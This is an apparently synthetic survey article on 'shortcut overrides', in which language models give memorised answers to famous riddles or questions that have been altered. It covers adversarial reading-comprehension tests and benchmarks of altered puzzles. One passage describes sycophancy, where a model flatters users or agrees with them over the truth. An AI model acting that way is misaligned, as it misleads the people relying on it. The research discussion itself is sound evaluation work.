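# Shortcut overrides in language models: memorised answers to changed questions, and whether alignment training removes them

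## What a shortcut override is

A shortcut override is an error in which a language model answers a familiar question instead of the one it was asked. Language models learn by predicting text in enormous collections, which repeat many riddles, exam problems and everyday questions, nearly always with the same answer to each. If someone changes one detail of one of these questions so that the answer changes too, a model may still give the old answer.

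A shortcut override occurs when a language model gives the memorised answer to a familiar question that has been changed. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides in on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still answers that Friday is the horse has made a shortcut override. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) introduced their study, *The Riddle Riddle*, with this pair and found that nine recent models got only about half of thirty such altered riddles right.

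The error matters little in the cowboy example, but in a medical question it gives a patient with an unusual case the advice meant for the usual one. After training models to predict text, developers train them further, partly so that they do what the user asks. This further training might reduce the error, but there are also reasons to expect it to make the error more common.

### Three observations that identify it

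A wrong answer to the Monday riddle could have several causes, so the definition of a shortcut override requires three observations. The model solves the original question. It applies the original's answer or method to the altered version, in which a detail has been changed. It also solves a recast version, which keeps the altered question's logic but uses unfamiliar wording.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, wrote sets of questions of this kind. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The problem is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, because each meeting takes one from two of the counts and adds two to the other, so the difference between any two counts stays the same or changes by three.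 For a single colour to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of three, and the differences here are 2, 2 and 4. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The answer is now yes, and it is easy to see, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The recast version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and rivals who meet convert to the third club.

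If a model also fails the original question, the simplest explanation is ignorance, since it can't be repeating an answer it never stored. Success on the original also rules out a model that gets the changed version right only because it takes every riddle literally. Such a model would answer the changed Monday version correctly and the original Friday version incorrectly, and its success on Monday wouldn't show that the changed word had affected its answer.

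If the model instead solves the original but gets the altered version wrong in some new way, such as answering that the cowboy must have left on a Tuesday, that looks like misreading or a counting error. Misreading is hard to exclude completely even when the model gives the memorised answer, because a model that misread "Monday" as "Friday" would also give the answer about the horse. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had another model read the opening paragraphs of each solution, then computed accuracy only over solutions in which the tested model had taken in the altered condition. In one of their examples, the question describes a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile. The tested model registered this condition but then changed it to "temporarily infertile" and went on to the Fibonacci sequence, the stock answer to a famous problem about breeding rabbits.

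*MWE-ECL* (2026) reports a similar gap for phrases with both a literal and a figurative meaning, where an earlier passage determines which one applies. DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved the deciding detail 98.9% of the time, but in the 175 cases where that detail contradicted the phrase's usual meaning, the model chose the correct meaning only 80.6% of the time.

The recast version tests whether the model is unable to do the reasoning. A model that cannot pair off two equal groups will fail with football fans as well as with chameleons. Every model that Malek and colleagues tested on recast questions did better on them than on the altered ones, so the familiar wording must account for at least part of the failure. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition without a recast version. It counts an error when a model diagnoses a typical patient correctly, then gives the same diagnosis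 to a nearly identical patient whose few different findings point to another disease. Such an error is good evidence of a pull towards the first diagnosis, but the model might also know too little about the second disease to recognise it, and its answers for the two patients don't show which explanation is right.

Studies usually report averages over many questions, and an average doesn't show that one model met all three conditions on one question. A model's answer to the same question can also vary between attempts. In practice the test gives a rate of overrides, and it is always somewhat less certain that a particular wrong answer was an override than that the model makes overrides.

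### Why text prediction favours the error

During text prediction, training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the word that actually came next in a passage becomes more probable. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used Bayes' rule to work out what this should do to a model that someone later asks to solve problems. For a given input,

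P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how common that answer is in text generally. When a task has exactly one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every other candidate, so how common an answer is should make no difference. But a trained network only estimates the first factor, and its estimates for wrong candidates are slightly above zero. A common wrong answer can then score higher than a rare right one. McCoy and colleagues suppose only that a model's errors will look as if it multiplied the two factors, not that it actually does so.

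They found the expected pattern in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an even clearer example from the same line of work. When asked to count letters, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures illustrate the pull towards likely answers but are little evidence of how strong it is in current models.

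With a famous riddle, pressure also comes from the question's wording, because the riddle is a template whose wording alone predicts an answer. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how one changed word can be outweighed. The evidence is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of the stock answer against the straightforward one, so 0 means even odds. If the familiar wording contributes +5 and the changed detail −2, the total is +3, which still favours the stock answer.

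| Version | Familiar wording | Changed detail | Total | Probability of the stock or trick answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Friday to Friday) | +5 | 0 | +5 | 99% |
| Altered (Friday to Monday) | +5 | −2 | +3 | 95% |
| Recast (new story, same logic) | 0 | −2 | −2 | 12% |

The same two numbers account for all three observations. The changed word is enough to decide the answer in the recast version, but it lowers the probability of the horse by only four points in the altered version. The right answer would win there only if the changed word contributed more than 5 against the stock answer, or if the model treated that word as decisive however familiar the rest of the question was.

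Real models need not add evidence as neatly as the toy model, but one experiment comes close. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get a car cleaned. The template here is a question about a short trip, for which the usual advice is to walk. The models' weights are public, so the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" could be computed exactly. Compared with a trip for coffee, the need to bring the car lowered the log-odds of walking by roughly the same amount across distances, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. Six of the seven still favoured walking, with log-odds between 2.2 and 13.8. Distance still affected the answer in every model, much as it did for coffee, whereas it would have had no effect if the need for the car had decided the matter.

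Models probably give the changed detail so little weight partly because training text has few examples in which that one word reverses the answer. Another possible reason is that near-copies of famous riddles on the internet are often misquotations of the originals. Jang and colleagues describe a reasoning model that was given the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", treated it as a typo, and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that such errors are rational inference, because questions that sound like riddles nearly always contain a trick. They answer that the model has still failed to check whether this one does. The objection seems right about the source of the error, but someone who meant the changed question still gets a wrong answer.

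### What each stage of training might do

Training on text prediction produces a base model, which continues text and has had no other training. The model stores the templates during this stage, and larger models may rely more heavily on what they have stored. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital. The larger models tended to answer from memory more often. But text prediction also teaches a model to use the details of a prompt, so more of it could make overrides more or less common.

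Instruction tuning trains a model further on instructions paired with good responses. Because those responses answer the instruction as written, this stage should lead the model to give more weight to a changed detail. But the example collections also have regularities of their own. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews research suggesting that models learn false associations from these collections, but notes that few studies had examined this.

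In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the second model rates highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version. In constitutional training, written principles guide how responses are revised and rated. Human raters who notice a wrong answer will mark it down, which should weaken overrides, but a rater in a hurry may recognise the riddle and reward the memorised answer.

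The penalty can also keep the wrong answer ahead. In the standard formula, the best attainable log-odds equal the starting log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by the strength of the penalty. In the toy example, the horse starts with a lead of +3. If the penalty's strength is 1 and the correct answer earns 2 more units of reward than the horse, the horse still leads by +1, a probability of 73%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows mathematically that an inherited bias can even grow, in some cases until one answer has all the probability, and that this can happen even when the second model represents people's preferences perfectly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's outputs. That would help with an altered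 question if the correct answer was already ahead, and hurt if the stock answer was.

Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching answers that a program can check, usually in mathematics and coding, and the model learns to write out long reasoning before it answers. A model that writes "Friday, Saturday, Sunday, Monday" is using the changed word to count the days, so it should be less likely to give the memorised answer about the horse. But this training also rewards whatever methods solve standard problems, which may make those methods harder for the model to set aside. Jang and colleagues found that as reasoning models wrote more, their reasoning often drifted further towards the familiar solution.

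So far nothing suggests that later training changes all models in the same direction. When Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their further-trained versions, the share of answers from memory fell by an average of 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and rose by 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. It fell by 5.0 in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3. Contradicting a stored fact differs from altering a riddle, but in both cases the prompt conflicts with the model's stored knowledge.

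### Other names, and errors of a different kind

Researchers have given this failure, or something close to it, several names. The closest is "phantom recall", which Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) use in *PHANTOM RECALL* for a model confidently reproducing a memorised solution that no longer fits an altered puzzle. "Context corruption", from Malek and colleagues, is broader because it covers any wrong or needless material carried over from the original puzzle, even when the final answer is correct. For example, OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to the altered chameleon question, but its reasoning used remainders, as in the original, and didn't include pairing off the two equal groups. This is context corruption, but it would count as a success in a study that scores only final answers.

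Jang and colleagues' term "reasoning rigidity" is narrower in one respect, because it applies only when the model understood the condition it then ignored. Li and colleagues use "heuristic override" for cases where a model follows an obvious cue, such as a short distance, over an unstated requirement. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls the same failure "salience bias". These cases require more of a model than the cowboy question does, because the model has to infer the need to bring the car, whereas "Monday" is stated in the question.

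The term "Einstellung effect" comes from psychology. In Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments, published in 1942, people who had solved several problems by one method kept using it on later problems that had a simpler solution. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) applied the term to language models, and Chen and colleagues use it for diagnosis. The broader category is "shortcut learning", which Song and colleagues define as reliance on decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. It also includes many other behaviours, such as preferring whichever option comes first in a list.

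A shortcut override differs from verbatim regurgitation, in which a model reproduces a stretch of its training text. Researchers test for regurgitation by giving the model the beginning of a passage and measuring the probability it assigns to the rest, as *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) does. An override can happen without any copied sentences, so a filter that blocked copied text would not catch "Friday is the horse". The two are still related, since Fascendini and colleagues found that models did worse on the altered form of riddles they could recite.

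A shortcut override differs from hallucination in the usual sense, which means making up facts. The horse answer is correct for another riddle, although a model may invent details to justify it here.

Sycophancy is close to the opposite error, because a sycophantic model gives too much weight to what the user has written and a model that makes a shortcut override gives it too little. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes sycophancy as putting flattery or agreement with a user's stated beliefs ahead of truth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that it arises partly because raters endorse responses that match their own views. Remedies for the two errors could conflict. For example, training a model to keep to what it knows when a user insists on a falsehood might also teach it to give the memorised answer to a changed question.

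## Adversarial tests of reading comprehension, 2017 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers developed most of the methods for detecting shortcut overrides, using systems that answered questions about a short passage. Those systems had begun to score nearly as well as people, and some researchers suspected that they were matching words rather than reading.

The main benchmark was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), for which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had paid online workers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. The usual measure is the F1 score, which gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer and the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave. If the correct answer is "Broncos" and the system gives "Denver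 Broncos", the shares are 50% and 100% and the F1 score is 67. By 2017 the best system averaged 84.7, and people averaged 91.2.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of each paragraph. The sentence resembled the question without answering it, so the correct answer stayed the same.

Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. Suppose the question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program first replaces names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites, which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" It then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park". Next, hand-written rules combine the changed question and the fake answer into the statement "The NBC division of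 Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowdworkers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the real answer. Up to five versions remain, and the test uses the one on which the system does worst.

One paragraph, about the Super Bowl, said that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a leading system, BiDAF Ensemble, correctly named Elway. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, the system answered "Jeff Dean".

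Across sixteen published systems, AddSent lowered the average F1 score from 75.4 to 36.4. A second procedure, AddAny, ignores grammar and searches for the ten-word string, drawn from common English words and the question itself, that lowers the score most. The resulting gibberish lowered the average for the four systems tested from 75.7 to 6.7. People's scores on AddSent also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that fall came from counting only the worst of several attempts, which picks up people's occasional slips. When the added sentence was chosen at random, people scored 89.2.

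Jia and Liang called the weakness overstability, because the reading systems treated a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC. Image classifiers may have the opposite problem, oversensitivity, when noise that no person can see changes their answer. A shortcut override is also a case of overstability, but an override test changes the correct answer, whereas AddSent leaves it the same. For tasks such as translation, Jia and Liang suggested changing the meaning of the input and looking for cases where the output stays the same, as tests with altered riddles now do.

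### Answering without the passage

A partial-input test trains a system on examples with some essential part missing. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) ran such tests on five benchmarks by shuffling the questions or replacing the passages with random text. In one benchmark, the system fills in a missing word in a sentence that follows a passage from a children's book. When the missing word was a verb, one system got 55.7% right without the passage and 52.5% with it. In another benchmark, the system names a person in the news. A system that never saw the real question was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% for one that did.

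Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, applied the test to natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They gave a simple classifier only the hypothesis. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI, a large dataset for this task, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

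The clues came from the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. To write a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote about a cat when the premise described a dog. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also exploit clues in hypotheses written by language models.

An above-chance score from part of the input proves that the dataset contains a cue that predicts the answer, but not that a system with the whole input uses that cue. It also doesn't identify the cue, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out. To test whether ordinary systems used the cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier got each example right. The best of three systems scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. That gap suggests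 reliance on the cues, but the remaining examples may be harder for other reasons. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger proposed a more direct check in 2022, using edited examples to see whether systems with the full input rely on the cues.

A low partial-input score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some easy patterns appear only when a system has the full input. SQuAD seems to be an example. Kaushik and Lipton measured F1 scores of 4.0 without the passage and 14.8 without the question, against 79.1 with both, and judged the dataset unusually well designed. But AddSent exploits the overlap between the question and a sentence in the passage, which a system can't detect without both the question and the passage.

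Later tests use the same idea as a control. In the car-wash experiment described earlier, the trip for coffee measures how strongly a short distance favours walking when nothing else affects the choice. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) directly tests automatic judges that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's work. It moves a cue elsewhere in the record, leaves the error in place, and checks whether the judge's answer changes.

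### Predicting the wrong answer

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) took three rules they suspected inference systems of using and generated sentence pairs for which each rule gives the right answer and pairs for which it gives the wrong one. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs, labelled only for whether the first sentence implies the second. The strongest of the four systems they tested was BERT, a Google language model that they had trained further on MultiNLI.

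| Rule: a sentence implies... | Example where the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
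| any complete grammatical unit within it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set but 4% to 16% on the HANS pairs where the rule fails. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so BERT was nearly always giving the answer that the rule predicts. Crowdworkers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well whether the rule worked or failed.

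BERT scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the first's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Inability doesn't explain such errors well, because earlier research had found that BERT did well on a task that requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues attributed the errors mostly to the MultiNLI training set, which had 2,158 examples that fitted the overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it.

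Following HANS, override tests specify in advance which wrong answer the shortcut would produce, such as "Friday is the horse", and look for separate evidence that the model can do the reasoning. Override tests now use the recast version for this second check.

### Small edits that change the answer

Two projects developed the matched pair, two questions that differ by a small edit that changes the correct answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, with as few changes as possible. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes" became "one of the wildest ever scenes" and three stars became eight. The film's genre stays the same, so a system that relies on genre will give both versions the same label. A small neural network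 trained on original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones. BERT's accuracy fell less on reviews, but in natural language inference it fell by more than 30 points when crowdworkers had edited the premise.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents contrast sets for ten datasets. A contrast set is a test question together with a few slightly edited versions, most of which have a different correct answer. Experts, usually the people who had built the dataset, wrote the edits, mostly without consulting any model, so that the edits wouldn't target the quirks of one system.

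They also introduced a stricter score, consistency, which is the share of sets in which a system answers every version correctly, including the original. A system that ignores the edited word and always gives both members of a pair the same answer gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy is 50%, which could be mistaken for partial ability, but its consistency is zero.

On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage, a leading system had an F1 score of 79.9 on original questions and 54.2 on edited ones, with a consistency of 39.0%. Among long-standing language tasks, scores were lowest on grammatical analysis. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" describes "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it describes "demanded". The system was consistent on only 17.3% of such sets, so it usually got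 at least one version wrong. BERT did much better on film reviews, with a consistency of 77.8%.

To check whether the edited questions were simply harder, some of the researchers answered questions that others in the team had edited, for four of the datasets. Their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, less than the systems' scores did on the same datasets. Gardner and colleagues also stress that a contrast set can only reveal faults, so a system that passes may still fail on edits that the set doesn't include.

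Today's altered riddles and car-wash questions use the same design as contrast sets. But the original in a contrast set was an ordinary question from the test set, so there was no reason to think that a system had memorised it. A system could fail a contrast set by following a general rule, such as treating certain words as a sign of a bad review, without having memorised any answer.

### Passages that contradict stored knowledge

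The closest predecessor of the shortcut override test involves a stored answer. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) took questions that a system had answered correctly from a passage and changed the answer in the passage. In one example, the question was whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the original passage said that it declared war on Germany. The edited passage said Taiwan instead, but the system still answered "Germany".

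This procedure covers the first two of the three observations that identify an override, but it has no recast version. Longpre and colleagues measured the tendency with a memorisation ratio,

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of altered cases in which the system gives the original answer and p_s is the share in which it gives the substitute. For example, if a system gives the original answer in 20% of cases, the substitute in 50% and something else in 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio leaves out the other wrong answers, which were common in these experiments.

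Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a text-generating model from Google, after training it on a collection of real questions called Natural Questions. Its memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from that training, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and only 1.5% on new questions with new answers. Most of the memorised answers therefore seem to have come from the training on Natural Questions and not from T5's earlier training on general text. The ratio for familiar answers also rose with model size, from under 15% for the version with 60 million weights to at least 50% for the one with 11 billion.

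The ratio also depended on the training passages. It was higher when they were less relevant, presumably because T5 learned to answer without passages that often lacked the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found much less memorisation in a system that trained with several passages per question, with rates under 3.6% on Natural Questions and under 8.5% on a trivia dataset.

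Whether "Germany" is a mistake depends on what the user wants. The United States did fight Germany, and someone who wants the truth is better off with a system that distrusts the passage. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this for nonsensical substitutions, and suggest that resisting them might help protect against planted misinformation. An altered riddle avoids the problem, because the person asking decides which day the cowboy leaves, so no outside fact can make "Monday" false. The substitutions were also imperfect. People picked out the intended answer in 82% of passages with a substitute from the same dataset, compared with 91% of the original passages.

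*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reused the memorisation ratio on language models. The false statement about London and Poland in the first section is an example of the same kind of test.

### What retraining fixed

The obvious remedy in each of these projects was to train on the kind of example that had caused the failure. Jia and Liang tried this first. When they added automatically generated distracting sentences to one system's training data, its F1 score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, hardly better than its 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names like "Jeff Dean".

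In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), Wang and Bansal removed those two clues by placing the sentence at random positions and drawing the fake answers from the whole dataset. The table gives F1 scores for a stronger system after each kind of training.

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor at end | Distractor at start | Distractor at start, new fake answers |
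|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent examples | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied examples | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

Varied training clearly worked better, though every test here still used the same basic trick of inserting a sentence that resembles the question.

Retraining on HANS-like examples had a similar limit. After BERT trained on examples of all thirty HANS sentence types, it scored close to 100% on new examples of those types. McCoy and colleagues then withheld some types from training to test whether BERT could generalise to them. On pairs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors", its score rose from 8% to 84%. But on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the first sentence implies the second, its score fell from 100%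 to 0%. The added training had included only passive sentences that did not imply their partners, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that passive sentences never imply anything.

Training on both original and edited reviews brought the small network to 81.7% accuracy on the originals and 92.0% on the edited ones. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested the method on natural language inference, comparing datasets of similar size. They found that training with edited examples was no better than training with ordinary ones, and could make a system less robust on difficult examples.

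The entity swaps gave the best result. Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to the training set, and the memorisation ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with new answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, but accuracy on the training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%. Because the substitutes varied between examples, the system couldn't succeed by learning to reject a few names.

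*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes retraining a system on a small number of the difficult examples to help locate the cause of a failure. If the system then does well on the difficult test without getting worse on the original one, the earlier training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails, the weakness probably lies in the model. These results call for caution in studies of alignment training, because better scores on one set of altered questions could mean that a model attends more to details, or only that it has learned to recognise that kind of alteration.

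### From one dataset to the web

The systems of this period, including those first trained on general text, like BERT and T5, learned their task from one dataset, which made their shortcuts fairly easy to study. McCoy and colleagues could count the training examples that contradicted a rule and add more. Language models that answer questions directly learned their shortcuts from a large part of the web, where nobody can easily count how often a riddle or a changed version of it appears.

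*Guiding LLM to Fool Itself* (Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2023) tested whether shortcuts that misled earlier reading systems also misled newer models. GPT-4 edited passages following instructions based mainly on findings about those earlier systems, such as to add a distracting sentence or move the answer away from words that also appear in the question. GPT-3.5, an older model, helped select the most misleading versions. After manual checks removed edits that affected the correct answer, GPT-4's own F1 score on SQuAD fell from 87.4 on the original passages to 69.8 on the edited ones.

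Levy and colleagues also had GPT-4 extend and rephrase the passages without giving it information about shortcuts, and its score on these versions fell to 79.2. Ordinary editing would therefore have caused nearly half of the drop, while the targeted instructions and the selection caused the remaining 9.4 points. The experiment provides little evidence about overrides in current models, because the models tested are now several generations old and the edits left the correct answer unchanged. It does show that shortcuts known from systems trained on a single dataset could still mislead a model trained on far more text.

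Training on the web also adds shortcuts that are tied to a single question, such as answering "Friday is the horse" to one riddle, whereas the overlap rule applied to any pair of sentences. Random questions from a test set would rarely expose such a narrow shortcut, so researchers now start from famous questions whose answers a model has almost certainly memorised.

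## Famous puzzles with one detail changed

The most direct way to test for shortcut overrides is to take a puzzle that models have almost certainly memorised, change a detail so that the answer changes, and compare scores on the two versions. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with sets of 25 to 158 puzzles. In all four, models generally did much worse on the altered puzzles, even though many changes made the puzzle easier.

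### How far scores fall

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles from websites and made each one trivial with as small an edit as possible. In one of the originals, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on, which leaves 10 lockers open at the end. In the altered version, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers are left open. A Gemini model from Google answered 10 to both.

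Four people marked the answers by hand. Ten models scored between 64% and 94% on the originals and between 18% and 74% on the altered versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest fall, 61.9 points, from 79.4% to 17.5%. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest, 13.4 points, from 87.6% to 74.2%. (The paper's text gives these two gaps as 54 and 9.1, which don't match the scores in its own table.)

These scores don't measure how often a model fails when someone changes a famous puzzle at random. Malek and colleagues told the people writing the altered versions to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to try a different edit if the models didn't. The set therefore consists of changes that had already fooled at least one model.

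*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger fall in scores with easier questions. Its test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text questions in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Scores fell by an average of 52 points. OpenAI's o1 went from 86% to 30%, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, went from 86% to 23%.

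RoR-Bench also has 57 pairs of questions about pictures, many of them famous optical illusions. One picture shows identical shaded diamonds that together seem to get darker from top to bottom. The altered question asks whether each diamond gets darker from top to bottom. The answer is no, because each gets darker from bottom to top. GPT-4.5 scored 91% on the original questions and 18% on the altered ones. Yan and colleagues noticed that the OpenAI models whose scores fell most were much more likely than Claude models to name the picture's source in their answers. Recognising the illusion helped them with the original question and probably misled them on the altered one.

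Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. They describe accuracy on the originals as nearly perfect. On the altered versions, o3 did best, with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%. Five small open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%, though an automatic judge marked their answers.

Some of the wrong answers in this study may not be overrides, because the intended answers are debatable. In one altered puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the familiar version, the lions have starved to death. Several models wrongly answered that these lions would be dead too, though lions can easily go three days without food. But the intended answer is the first room, apparently because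 the fire is in a fireplace, which many careful readers would miss. In another puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur, and the intended answer is that the dog is bald. This replaces the old trick with a new one, so a model could fail just because it missed the new trick.

Fascendini and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the trick from each of their 30 riddles. "What do you call a fly without wings?" (a walk) became "What do you call a fly with wings?" (a fly). Nine models answered every riddle ten times, averaging 84.9% correct on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. In 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had treated the riddle as a trick question.

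The models had to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, with extended thinking turned off. The results therefore apply to quick answers, and a model that worked through the riddle first might do better.

The marking was also generous, because the main results accept any answer that makes logical sense. In the cowboy riddle given to the models, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer key accepts the answer that the horse's name is Sunday and the cowboy left on Monday. That answer still uses the trick from the original, so the 50.7% may count some overrides as correct. When only the intended answer was accepted, the difference between originals and altered versions was larger.

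### How much of the fall comes from the wording

Of these four studies, only the one by Malek and colleagues includes recast puzzles, which help separate the effect of misleading wording from that of difficulty. They had o1 or a Gemini model rewrite 64 of the altered puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. Since only the wording differs, the recast score minus the altered score estimates how much resemblance to a famous puzzle lowers the score.

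| Model | Original | Altered | Recast | Recast minus altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% | 9 |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% | 6 |
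| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% | 5 |

The difference is about twelve questions out of 64 for GPT-4o and about three for o3. A difference of three could easily be chance, but all nine differences are in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The way Malek and colleagues chose the questions may still have exaggerated the differences. They kept altered versions that models had failed, and they kept a recast version only if the model that wrote it had also solved it. Choosing hard altered questions and easy recast ones would produce a gap even if wording made no difference. This can't easily explain GPT-4o's result, since GPT-4o didn't write or check the recast questions, but it could account for some of the smaller differences.

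The scores in this table also can't be compared with those from the full set of 97. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91 of the 97 originals in the full set but 46 of these 64, which would leave 45 correct answers among the other 33 puzzles. Malek and colleagues must have collected or marked the two sets of answers separately, so comparisons within the table are safer.

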